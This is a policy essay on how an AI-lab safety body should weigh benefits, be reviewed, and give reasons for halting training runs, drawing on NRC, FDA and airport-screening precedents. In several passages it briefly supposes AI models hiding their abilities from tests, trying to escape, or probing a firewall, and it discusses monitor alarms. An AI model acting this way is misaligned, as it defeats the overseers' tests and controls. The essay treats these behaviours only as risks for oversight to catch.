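The mission statement that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in January 2025 leans towards weighing safety against benefit. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes both the old and new versions. Under the old one, the NRC regulated nuclear materials "to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". Under the new one, it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.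 Taken literally, that makes deployment a means of protection, so refusing to license a reactor could look like a failure even if the reactor was dangerous.

President Trump's executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, followed in May 2025. In it, Trump complained that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without properly considering the drawbacks of doing so. He told it to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety, health and the environment. He also pointed out that other ways of generating electricity carry risks, such as pollution, an argument that even a regulator concerned only with safety could accept.

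Much of the order concerns speed. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. The agency charges applicants by the hour, and the order caps those fees, so the agency loses income if a review runs long. That gives it a reason to finish on time, whatever its officials think of nuclear power's benefits.

By late 2026 the NRC had acted on a good deal of this:

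- **Staff guidance.** In NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report to Congress, the agency told employees to consider "what can go right" as well as what can go wrong, and promised to measure how promptly they worked. The same guidance calls safety and security the starting point for every decision.
- **Evidence from other agencies.** A rule completed in October lets companies support an application with test data from military and Energy Department reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that they must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the two reactors that could affect safety.
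- **Hearings.** When opponents contest a licence, the NRC now aims to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, where hearings often used to take several years. They will start while the technical review is still under way, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish revising all its rules. In March the agency said it was on schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

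Most of these changes affect how quickly the NRC decides and what evidence it accepts. Neither October rule relaxes the safety standard a reactor must meet. The plan to drop ALARA goes further, but keeps the dose limits. So far, the deadlines seem to have changed the NRC more than the instruction to count benefits has, although both came from the same politicians and reinforce each other.

### Why a one-sided body might work better

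A safety body that cares only about danger may find more of it. Two economic models explain why, and both apply best when someone other than that body makes the final decision.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) compare a single neutral investigator with two who argue for opposite sides, as lawyers do in court. In their model, an organisation can reward investigators based on its final decision, but can't see how hard they looked for evidence. Equally strong evidence on both sides cancels out, so the decision is the same as if nobody had looked.

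Suppose a laboratory has a cautious plan for a training run and asks one investigator to look for reasons to make it bolder and reasons to abandon it. Each search has a 50% chance of finding something convincing, and the investigator earns a bonus if the plan changes. Searching on one side earns the bonus half the time, and searching on both earns it no more often, because the two findings cancel out a quarter of the time. The investigator has no reason to do the second search for no extra pay. The laboratory can't solve this by paying for an unchanged plan, since an investigator who did nothing would collect that bonus too.

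If the laboratory offered each of two advocates a bonus for winning, both would have a reason to search for evidence. If they worked one after the other, the laboratory could pay them less, but it would decide more slowly or with less evidence.

Good safety researchers don't work only for bonuses, so the model exaggerates the problem, but the difficulty is real when testing AI systems. If a team tries to make a system misbehave and finds nothing, its managers can't easily tell whether the system is safe or the team gave up too soon.

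Bubb and Warren study a president who appoints the head of an agency that looks for hazards, such as pollutants, and then writes rules about them. People who care more about the hazard look harder, but they also write rules that are too strict. The president should still choose somebody who cares more about the hazard than the president does, because a small bias does little damage to each rule but considerably increases the effort put into looking.

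The effect can be large. Suppose the agency's chance of finding a hazard is proportional to what the agency would gain from dealing with it. An agency head who cares one and a half times as much about safety as the president does then works more than twice as hard as a neutral head (one who cares as much as the president). Each rule is worth 25% less to the president because it is too strict, but the total value to the president rises by 69%. If a neutral reviewer sets the final rule, the same agency works slightly less hard, but the total value is double that of a neutral agency working alone.

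In the simplest version of the model, a president who has a reviewer should appoint the most committed agency head available. The reviewer should also lean slightly towards strictness to keep the agency motivated.

Bubb and Warren use the early EPA as an example. In 1970 President Nixon's advisers considered putting pollution control in the same department as natural resources. Some worried that miners, loggers and other developers would drown out the environmentalists, and Nixon created a separate agency with a single mission. A year later his budget office began to review the EPA's rules, partly to make the agency consider costs.

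Later presidents kept the arrangement, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) now does the reviews. In January 2010 the EPA proposed a much tighter limit on ozone, and in September 2011 OIRA stopped it on President Obama's behalf. The EPA could focus solely on cleaner air because someone else was responsible for the cost.

The example fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because presidents also appoint committed people to please their supporters. Bubb and Warren do not test their explanation against this alternative.

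### Where the arrangement breaks down

A contest between two sides leaves out anyone neither side represents. At a joint laboratory, the safety body would argue against a run and the research team would argue for it. The team would mention future patients when that helped its case, but it would argue just as hard for a run that mainly helped its members' careers. If a decider therefore counted only a tenth of the benefit the team claimed for the borderline run, the loss would look nearly five times as large as the benefit, and the decider would refuse.

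The joint laboratory could pay somebody to represent the public. Many American states have an office that argues for households when a utility asks to raise its prices. A similar office at the laboratory could estimate how much a training run would benefit people outside the laboratory, and say so when the benefit was small. It would need its own budget and access to the team's plans, or it would end up repeating the team's figures.

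The safety body might also hide evidence. In another version of Bubb and Warren's model, the agency sometimes learns whether a hazard is serious or minor. It can withhold this from the reviewer but can't lie about it. An agency that wants strict rules may stay silent about a minor hazard so that the reviewer assumes the hazard is average. The reviewer may then be stricter than even the agency wants.

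Whether the agency stays honest depends on how much more it cares about safety than the reviewer does. Suppose serious and minor hazards are equally common and a serious one is twice as harmful. The agency will report everything if it cares about safety up to 1.25 times as much as the reviewer. If a serious hazard is ten times as harmful, the limit rises to 3.25, because silence about a minor hazard would cause a much bigger overreaction. But if serious hazards are still ten times as harmful and only one hazard in a hundred is serious, the limit falls to about 1.05. A safety body for AI may well see many small warning signs and very few that matter, so whoever makes the decision should be able to see the raw test results.

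A reviewer adds little if it shares the agency's leanings. Independent agencies such as the NRC were largely exempt from OIRA's review until a presidential order in February 2025. By 1 September, OIRA had spent 46 days reviewing a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The president, who wants many more reactors, directs OIRA and chooses the NRC's chairman, so neither OIRA nor the NRC has much reason to look for risks that the other has missed.

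A one-sided body that no one reviews can provoke a backlash. In 1977 President Carter appointed Michael Pertschuk, a committed consumer advocate, to lead the Federal Trade Commission, which the White House did not review. The commission proposed restricting television advertising aimed at children, and Congress responded by limiting its powers.

Finally, the decider will worry about blame. Someone who had overruled the laboratory's own safety experts would be an obvious target after an accident, so a nervous decider might accept every objection. The body would then have a safety-only mandate in practice. Obama's decision on ozone shows that leaders do sometimes overrule safety officials, but voters judge a president on many other things. A committee that only settled disputes over training runs would be much more exposed to blame.

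### Could managers use a benefit clause to weaken the body?

One objection to mentioning benefits in a mandate is that managers will use the clause against the safety body it is meant to guide. A laboratory director could cite the clause to argue that the body was blocking too much, then cut its staff.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a sentence about benefits helped to justify a smaller role for outside safety experts, although Congress had not ordered that change. In 2024 Congress asked for a mission statement about not limiting benefits unnecessarily. Ten months later, Trump's order called the agency's structure and staffing "misaligned with the Congress's directive", told it to reorganise, and required staff cuts, although some teams, such as those licensing new reactors, could grow. The order also told the NRC to shrink its independent safety committee to the legal minimum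 and limit the committee's licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The NRC's rule of November 2026 repeated that phrase, Newsroom America reported.

But Trump probably didn't need the clause. He dismissed Hanson from the NRC in June 2025 without citing the Act or giving any public reason. The FDA had no such new duty and still lost many staff to cuts. NASA's safety offices were weak because the shuttle programme paid for much of their work, not because anyone had told them to value launches. AI Now points to another pressure on the FDA, which must regularly submit its budget to the companies whose fees support it.

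The clause gave Trump a respectable argument for changes that he could have tried to make anyway. Such an argument matters more at a laboratory where the safety body's independence rests mainly on its charter than at an agency whose budget and appointments politicians already control. It might give the laboratory's director a justification for changes that the director otherwise lacked. A director who controls the safety body's money and jobs is still the greater danger, because that director can weaken it under any mandate.

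A charter could reduce the risk by putting the duty to weigh benefits in the decider's mandate, not the safety body's. It could also state that the duty applies only to decisions about particular training runs, never to budgets, staffing or access to models. A director who wanted a smaller safety team would then have to justify it on other grounds and get the member states to agree.

This division makes most sense if the safety body can order holds by itself. A short hold needs much less evidence than a refusal, so a body that ignored benefits would seldom do much harm by stopping the borderline run for a few days. Benefits become important when the body wants to turn the hold into a halt, and the decider could take over then. The charter would have to limit how long a hold may last and how often the body may renew it, since otherwise the body could keep renewing a hold and never need to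 ask the decider for a halt.

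## Reviewing the safety body's record, including its halts

Whatever a safety body's mandate requires it to weigh, somebody has to check whether it decides well. Counting accidents hardly works, because most of the training runs it permits will go well even if it was careless, and the runs it blocks have no outcome to judge.

### Why a clean record proves little

If a body permits 40 training runs, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the chance that all 40 avoid disaster is 0.999^40, or about 96%. A body that permitted runs with several times that risk would probably have a clean record too.

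| Risk of disaster in each run | Chance that 40 runs all go well |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 82% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |

With the usual stakes of 1 and 99, the body in the last row makes a bad decision every time it permits a run, because each run loses one unit on average. It still has almost an even chance of a spotless record. If an outsider starts out thinking that a body is equally likely to be running a 0.1% risk or a 2% risk, then after 40 safe runs the outsider should still see about a one in three chance that the risk is 2%.

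A disaster would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late, and about 4% of the careful bodies would have one anyway. So a reviewer needs to count events that happen more often.

### Scoring forecasts on smaller questions

Before each run, every member of the body could write down probabilities for questions that will have clear answers within months. Will the model score above a set mark on a hacking test? Will outside testers get round its safeguards within 100 hours? Will the monitors raise an alarm that staff can't explain?

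The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) used it in a large forecasting experiment. The score is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if that answer happened, 0 if not). Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. If a member gives an 80% chance that the model will pass the hacking test and it does, the score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)², or 0.08. If the model fails the test, the score is 1.28. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 every time.

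Members get the best average score by writing the probability they believe. Reporting a probability r when they believe p worsens their expected score by 2(r − p)². A member who believed the chance of a dangerous result was 20% but wrote 50% to justify a refusal would score 0.18 worse on average. After 30 such questions, that member would almost certainly be behind a colleague who wrote 20%. Scoring would therefore help expose members who exaggerate risks out of fear of blame.

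The method fails if the question is about the disaster itself. A member who believes the chance is 0.1% but writes 1% worsens their score by only 0.00016 points on average. Worse, until a disaster happens, whoever writes the lowest number gets the best score, even if they write zero every time.

The forecasting questions have to be about events more ordinary than catastrophes, and skill at predicting those may not carry over. A member might be excellent at forecasting test results and still misjudge whether a model that passes its tests would try to escape. When the body refuses a run, many questions about it can't be resolved, so some should be about tests that staff can do on the model as it stands. Someone outside the body should write the questions, because members who chose their own could pick easy ones. Chang and colleagues had to correct for this statistically, since their forecasters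 decided which questions to answer.

### A second panel that does not know the verdict

A reviewer could give a second panel the files from a sample of past cases, including permissions, refusals and halts. The panel would see the evidence the safety body had when it decided, but not the decision or the names of the body's members.

The second panel's main advantage is that nobody can blame it for an accident. If fear of blame is making the body too strict, the panel should often allow runs that the body blocked and rarely block runs that the body allowed. Suppose the two disagree on eight of 30 cases, and the body was stricter in seven of the eight. If they were equally strict, a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. The split would therefore be a reason to look harder at those seven files, but not proof that the body is too cautious.

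A panel with nothing at stake may also be careless. If the two groups disagree, that doesn't show which was right, and they may agree only because both believed the same misleading test report. Giving the panel raw test results as well as the research team's summary would make such a shared mistake less likely.

Keeping the panel blind would be difficult. Chang and colleagues managed something similar by removing names and probabilities from forecasters' written reasons before other trained forecasters rated them, but they had thousands of texts, so any one was hard to recognize. A joint laboratory might do only ten frontier runs a year, and most experts in the field would have heard which one had stopped. The reviewer could reduce the problem by using panel members from other fields for part of the work, or by changing details that don't affect the risk.

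### Going back to halted runs

When the body halts a run, the laboratory could store the partly trained model, the safety case and the test results. When better tests become available, a separate team could run them on the stored model to check whether the danger was real.

A reviewer would learn more from checking the particular fear behind each halt than from counting how many halted runs had been harmless. Even an impartial body stops many runs that would have gone well, so finding that nearly all the halted runs were harmless would be almost no evidence that the body was too strict. But if the body stopped ten runs because it suspected that the models were hiding their abilities, and a later test found no hiding in any of them, it was probably misreading the warning signs.

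The same team should apply the new tests to models the body allowed. Otherwise the review could find only wrongful blocks, and its reports would push the body to be more lenient.

Some halts can't be re-examined. If the body refuses a run before pre-training, there is no model to test, and a half-trained model may lack the abilities that would have made the finished one dangerous. Someone could also steal the stored weights, so the laboratory would have to guard them for years.

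### Test cases with known answers

Airports have long tested their security officers with false threats. Software occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this system, which many countries require. At many airports, officers who miss too many false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport that supplied the researchers' images, officers caught 88% of the false threats.

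That figure is the hit rate, and an officer who flagged every bag would have a hit rate of 100%. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains that one must also know the false alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that the officer flags. If reviewers judged a safety body only on planted dangers, it would soon learn to stop everything, so the queue must also contain planted safe cases.

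The two rates can separate skill from strictness. The standard measure, called d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Compare two imaginary bodies:

| | Dangerous test cases stopped | Safe test cases stopped | d′ | Adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict body | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| Lenient body | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.47 |

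By the standard measure, d′, the two are equally skilled and differ only in how readily they stop a run. But when Sterchi and colleagues reanalysed a test in which 31 airport officers flagged bags more readily because they were told to, d′ fell even though the officers were no worse at the job. An adjusted measure, which gives less weight to the false alarm rate, stayed constant. d′ may have fallen because prohibited items vary a lot in how hard they are to spot. Dangerous training runs presumably vary too, so a reviewer who used d′ alone might mistake a more cautious safety body for a less skilled one. The last column uses the version of the adjusted measure that the researchers recommend calculating alongside d′.

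Planted cases may also keep people alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied the tendency to miss rare things. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback, many or all of them containing a T, the students missed fewer Ts in the regular trials, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A safety team that practised on planted cases of stolen passwords might therefore get better at noticing those but not other problems.

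The main practical problem is making the fakes realistic. Screeners rated 34% of the false threats in Riz à Porta and colleagues' sample as unrealistic, for example because a gun was lying on top of a small purse. An entire fake frontier run would be far harder to disguise, because the members would know which runs their own laboratory was doing.

Unannounced tests would make more sense for the people who handle daily alarms than for the safety body itself, because those people see many cases. A test team could plant a log of a model probing a firewall, or a harmless log that looks alarming, and reveal the test before anyone stopped a real run. The body could instead review old or invented files, knowing that they were exercises, which would measure its judgement but not its everyday attention. Both tests would have few cases, so their results would be imprecise. If reviewers stopped 18 of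 20 cases that should be stopped, their measured hit rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

### What happens when speed is the target

Speed is much easier to measure than judgement, so governments often set targets for speed. The deadlines that came with the 1992 user-fee law sped up drug approval, but they may have led the FDA to approve some drugs it should have examined longer.

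Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, studied whether the timing of a drug's FDA approval was related to its later safety problems. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that they used approvals from 1950 to 2004. Once reviews had legal deadlines, the FDA's chance of approving a drug was 3.4 times as high in the final two months before the deadline as earlier or later in the review. This pattern did not exist in the previous four decades. Drugs approved in those two months were also more likely to have safety problems later. The researchers checked whether these drugs had been riskier to begin with, for instance because more of them were the first of their kind, and found no sign that they were.

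The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed some too. The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors can noticeably change them.

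Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that it left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained errors. Using their own data, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the original study.

Later evidence tends to support Carpenter. In a study summarised by the BMJ, the FDA approved 52 drugs, nearly a quarter of the total, within 60 days of their deadline. New safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among those drugs (plausible range 1.2 to 3.1). Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest. The quickly reviewed drugs may simply have been easier cases, but the pattern suggests that the problems come from rushing to finish hard cases, not from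 speed in general.

Officials also seem to hurry without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea granted 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved in such surges had more reported side effects, including deaths. The FDA responded that only about 12% of its approvals of entirely new drugs now come in December (*FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, Becker's Hospital Review).

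Cohen and colleagues think officials err towards approval because anyone can count approvals immediately, while side effects take years to appear. They could not see when regulators rejected drugs, so they can't say whether rejections surged along with approvals. They also accept that the surge in approvals might do more good than harm if the usual standard is too strict.

A speed target for a body that oversees AI training could easily do more harm than good. Suppose a deadline saves 5% of the benefit of each run, or 0.05 units. Permitting a single run with a 5% risk loses 4 units on average, as much as the deadline saves over 80 runs. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that in a mathematical model of deadlines, doubling the penalty for lateness could make the error four times as large, or even larger.

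Whether an overworked body permitted or blocked too much would depend partly on what happened when it missed a deadline. It would permit too much if runs could then start automatically, as drugs could go on sale under the 1938 law, and block too much if a missed deadline counted as refusal. The laboratory can avoid both errors by publishing how long decisions take, without tying rewards to those times, and by letting the body extend a review for a stated reason. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second review before final clearance. A laboratory could do the same for runs approved in the last few days before a deadline.

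### Judging officials by results or by method

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached a decision. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments on when having to answer to others makes judgement better or worse. Chang and colleagues describe a common design in which people must justify their reasoning to an audience whose preferences they don't know. This design has been moderately effective at reducing some biases.

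Many of the older experiments favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their results. People who had to answer for results tended to think in less complex ways and to stick with failing projects they had already put money into. Sticking with a past decision is a real danger for a safety body, because members who had approved a run at three checkpoints might be reluctant to stop it at the fourth and make their earlier approvals look foolish.

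Most of those experiments lasted a single session, and the researchers already knew the right answers. Chang and colleagues tested 1,850 people for ten months on up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Everyone received the same training. Chang's team told one group that only accuracy would count. The team scored a second group on its methods, using measures of effort and blind ratings of written reasons, and a third equally on accuracy and methods.

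The average forecast of the outcome group had a Brier score of 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over time. A separate group that answered to nobody scored 0.41, but its members were not properly matched with the others. The one clear advantage of process accountability was that people wrote explanations that helped others forecast better.

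These forecasters learned the result of about three questions a month. A safety body gets that kind of feedback on test results and alarms, so outcome accountability suits its forecasts of those. It gets almost no feedback on its forecasts of catastrophes, so reviewers can judge only the method behind them: whether members read the raw evidence, looked for reasons against their first view, and used the threshold in the mandate.

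Judging the method also has a drawback. Chang and colleagues note that people who answer for their process often fall back on standard practice, because they can then say they did everything expected of them. A safety body could do the same by demanding an unnecessary extra test, much as nuclear operators spent too much on reducing tiny doses of radiation. Reviewers should therefore count it against the body when it required a test that could not have changed the decision.

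### Pay, reappointment and length of term

None of this research tested the pay or terms of safety officials, but some conclusions follow from it fairly directly. Nearly every safety body, careful or not, would earn a bonus for an accident-free year, and members could guarantee it by refusing every training run. A bonus for approvals or quick decisions would reward members for allowing runs they should have blocked, so fixed pay is safest. Each member can privately receive their own forecast scores and test-case results and use them to improve.

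Whoever controls reappointment can use it to influence members' votes. A single long term, perhaps seven years, would remove that influence. Leaver's finding that utility commissions with longer terms opened more reviews supports long terms. A long term would also give members time to collect a meaningful number of scored forecasts. One drawback is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, though staggered terms and regular training would help. Another is that a poor member would stay for years, so the charter could allow dismissal for serious failures of method, such as hiding a conflict of interest or voting without reading the file.

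An accident, or a halt that turns out to have been needless, should trigger an inquiry rather than automatic dismissal. Otherwise, members would start voting to protect their jobs.

### Who should do the reviewing

The laboratory's director should not run the review, because the director wants the models. The safety body should not run it either, because an organisation that tests itself can overestimate how well it performs. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's auditors, describes covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local staff normally ran these tests. When the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had a contractor repeat them at 40 airports, screeners did worse, apparently because they had often recognised the local testers. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after headquarters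 told local managers about it.

Record-keeping was also poor. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no results from tests using projected threat images. A later GAO review, according to Defense Daily, found that the TSA's separate inspections office produced sound covert tests, but the office that ran the checkpoints could not ensure the quality of its own. The TSA was moving the testing to the inspections office.

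Insiders can be stricter than outsiders, though. GAO also reports that pass rates in the screeners' annual skills test dipped in 2010, after the TSA replaced an outside contractor with its own staff, who marked less flexibly. What a reviewer stands to gain matters as well as its independence from the body.

People often try to please those they answer to. In a simulated meeting with advertising staff, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead managers to stress information that was socially acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate. The safety body would likewise speed up if it knew its reviewers thought it too slow, or halt more runs if it knew they feared AI. The charter could guard against this by requiring that reviewers be drawn by lot from a large pool, serve for one review each, and be paid from a fund that neither the director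 nor any single member state controls.

Ordinary auditors can do much of the work, such as scoring forecasts and checking that the records are complete. Only the second panel and the designers of test cases need deep knowledge of AI, so it is easier to find reviewers who don't hope to work for the laboratory or a rival.

The reviewers should have no power to reverse a decision or restart a run, and should normally look only at cases at least six months old. If they find a danger in a run that is still going, they should tell the body at once. Their samples should include cases where the body allowed a run, cases where it halted one, and cases where a separate decider overruled it, because exposing only one kind of mistake would bias the body's decisions, as in Leaver's model.

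Reviewers who had to certify that the safety body was sound would share the blame for the next accident, which would give them a reason to demand more halts. They could instead publish scores, error rates and the number of disagreements in each direction, and let the member states decide whether the body needs changing. Even this kind of review should start on a small scale. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, whose worst mistakes are also rare and very public, recommends carefully controlled field trials before anyone relies on a new system of accountability.

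## Requiring reasons for a halt

A duty to give reasons requires the safety body to state in writing why it stopped a training run and what would allow the run to resume. Reviewers need this record to judge the halt. Drug and nuclear regulators have worked under similar rules for decades.

### What a signature changes

A safety body that fears blame can usually stop a training run without anyone deciding against it. It can ask for one more test or leave a file unread until the research team gives up. If the body has to give reasons for a delay, someone must sign a decision that states the risk and the cost of waiting. Future patients still won't know what they are missing, but a finance minister who reads that a halt is wasting $48 million a week, over a risk that the body itself puts at 0.05%, can ask it to justify the halt.

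Members who try to write down their case for a halt may also find that they don't have one. If they do have one, reviewers can later score the probabilities they stated.

Requiring reasons for a halt is difficult because people often notice a danger before they can explain it, as did the engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*'s launch. A rule requiring a full written case before any halt would have silenced them as effectively as their managers did. The duty to give reasons should therefore be light at first and grow as the halt gets longer.

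### Suspicion for a hold, evidence for a halt

The threshold formula shows how fast the required risk should grow with the length of a stop. Take the usual stakes of 1 and 99, and suppose that each week of delay uses up 2% of the benefit and that the check at the end of the stop is always right. A one-week stop is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.02%, a ten-week stop if it exceeds 0.2%, and a 25-week stop if it exceeds 0.5%. After 50 weeks none of the benefit is left, so the threshold is 1%, the same as for a refusal.

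The body also has to justify each extension separately, because it can't recover the weeks already lost. Suppose the risk is 0.1% at the start and each week of testing would expose half of any remaining danger. The first week of delay causes a loss of 0.02 units and prevents an expected loss of about 0.05. If the tests find nothing, the risk falls to 0.05%, and a second week still prevents slightly more loss than it causes. After another clean week the risk is 0.025%, and a third week would cause a loss of 0.02 units to prevent one of about 0.012. The body should then let the run continue unless it has found something new.

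### How the FDA stops a drug trial

The FDA can order a clinical hold, which delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one already under way. In this report's terms, a clinical hold may be either a hold or a halt, since some last for years. The agency's staff manual *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) sets out the procedure.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| A company proposes its first trial of a drug | It may start after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold |
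| The FDA sees a problem | Staff must try to settle it with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk |
| The FDA orders a hold | A telephone call is enough |
| Written reasons | Due within 30 days, with the specific reasons and the steps the company must take |
| The company sends an incomplete reply | The FDA must tell it so within 14 days |
| The company sends a complete reply | The FDA must answer in writing within 30 days and explain its answer |
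| The FDA misses that deadline | The trial stays stopped, but staff must contact the company and file the reason for the delay |

A reply counts as complete if it addresses every problem in the FDA's letter, even if the FDA is not yet satisfied. Without that definition, the agency could avoid its own deadline by calling every unconvincing reply incomplete. Staff must also label lesser criticisms separately from the reasons for the hold, so the company knows what it has to fix. Only a division director can impose or lift a hold, and the director can't delegate that power to anyone more junior.

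When a company asks the FDA to lift a clinical hold, the agency must give it a written decision with reasons within 30 days. Congress added this requirement in 1997, in a law that FDA guidance quotes. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) put the deadline into the agency's regulations.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists fairly broad grounds for a hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risk. The FDA can also put a later trial on hold if its design clearly can't answer the question being studied. An AI safety body would need the missing-information ground most, because it often won't be able to say how dangerous a model is.

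Stopping a trial can hurt people. During a hold, patients normally have to stop taking the experimental drug, though the FDA can let them continue if that is safer. The agency can also order a partial hold, which stops only some trials or parts of a trial. A safety body could likewise cut off a model's access to tools while letting pre-training continue.

Ending a company's trial programme altogether requires more than a telephone call. The FDA must generally propose doing so first and give the company a chance to respond, under the regulation on termination in eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules. The threshold formula suggests the same gradation, although the FDA does not have to estimate at any stage how much the delay harms patients.

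Its time limits would be too long for AI. Thirty days is roughly 1% of the time a drug spends in trials and review. If a model takes nine months from the start of training to release, 1% of that is about three days, which seems a reasonable deadline for turning a spoken order into a written notice.

### New demands on approved reactors

The NRC's backfit rule covers cases where a regulator changes its mind after giving approval, as happened at the half-built plants of the 1970s. The rule's text in the eCFR requires a documented analysis before the NRC imposes a change on an existing plant. The analysis must show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, which rules out small improvements even if they are cheap. It must also show that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

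The NRC tightened the rule in the mid-1980s, after long arguments with power companies over what counted as a new requirement. GAO had concluded that companies should have to comply with a new requirement only if a designated official imposed it on the basis of a documented analysis.

A court struck down the new version in 1987 because it improperly allowed the NRC to consider costs, according to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC adopted a narrower version the next year. NRC (1998) explains that the cost test now has three exceptions, which broadly cover changes that bring a plant into line with existing rules, changes needed for adequate protection of the public, and changes to what "adequate protection" means.

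The NRC used these exceptions after Fukushima. NRC staff later recorded, in a list of safety orders, that a 2012 order for more reliable vents was based on adequate protection, so it needed no cost analysis. An order the same year for better instruments in spent fuel pools relied on an administrative exemption. The NRC justified a change as worth its cost only in 2013, when it required vents that would work in a severe accident, and it relied partly on numbers and partly on qualitative arguments. The first two orders may well have been right. But a frightened regulator will look for the exception that requires the least analysis, and whoever writes a laboratory's charter should expect its safety body to do the same.

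The backfit rule is particularly well suited to new demands on a run that the body has already approved. It would be a poor rule for first approvals because it would shift the burden of proof from the research team to the body, which would have to prove that refusing a run was worth the cost.

### Stopping for good news

Large drug trials usually have a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians, who see the results while the trial is running and advise the people in charge. The board works from stopping rules that the researchers wrote before the results came in.

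Harm is the most obvious reason to stop. In 1989 a board ended part of an American trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs widely to people who had survived heart attacks. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

Boards also stop trials because a drug works. In late 1987 another board ended the aspirin part of a study of about 22,000 American doctors, because aspirin was reducing heart attacks by more than 40%. Continuing would have kept half the doctors on a placebo for no good reason. A board can also stop a trial for futility, which means the trial has almost no chance of producing a useful answer.

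The rules have to account for repeated looks at the data. If a board checked a useless drug five times and applied the usual 5% test each time, it would wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires much stronger evidence early on. With three looks, the significance level is about 0.05% at the first, 1.4% at the second and 4.5% at the third. Many boards accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit, a one-sided standard chosen openly and in advance.

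A safety body that checks a run every day will also get false alarms by chance, so it should account for the number of checks when it sets its alarm levels. It could borrow benefit and futility rules too. A benefit rule would name the test result that restarts a run at once. A futility rule would end a stop by requiring the members to decide once no remaining test could change their votes. Futility rules can misfire, though, as one did in the trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

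### Refusal letters in public

Until recently, outsiders usually learned from a drug's maker why the FDA had refused it. FDA staff compared 61 refusal letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases and found that the releases contained only about 14% of the statements in the letters.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, all for drugs it had since approved. That September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs that were still unapproved, and said it would publish new ones soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets before publishing the letters.

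Carpenter and Ting could not measure wrongful refusals. Researchers who want to find them can now at least read the FDA's reasons and check whether later trials supported those reasons. The first batch of published reasons alone would have misled them, because every refusal in it was followed by an approval. It is too early to know whether publication has made FDA reviewers more careful or only more guarded in what they write.

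### The stop at ITER

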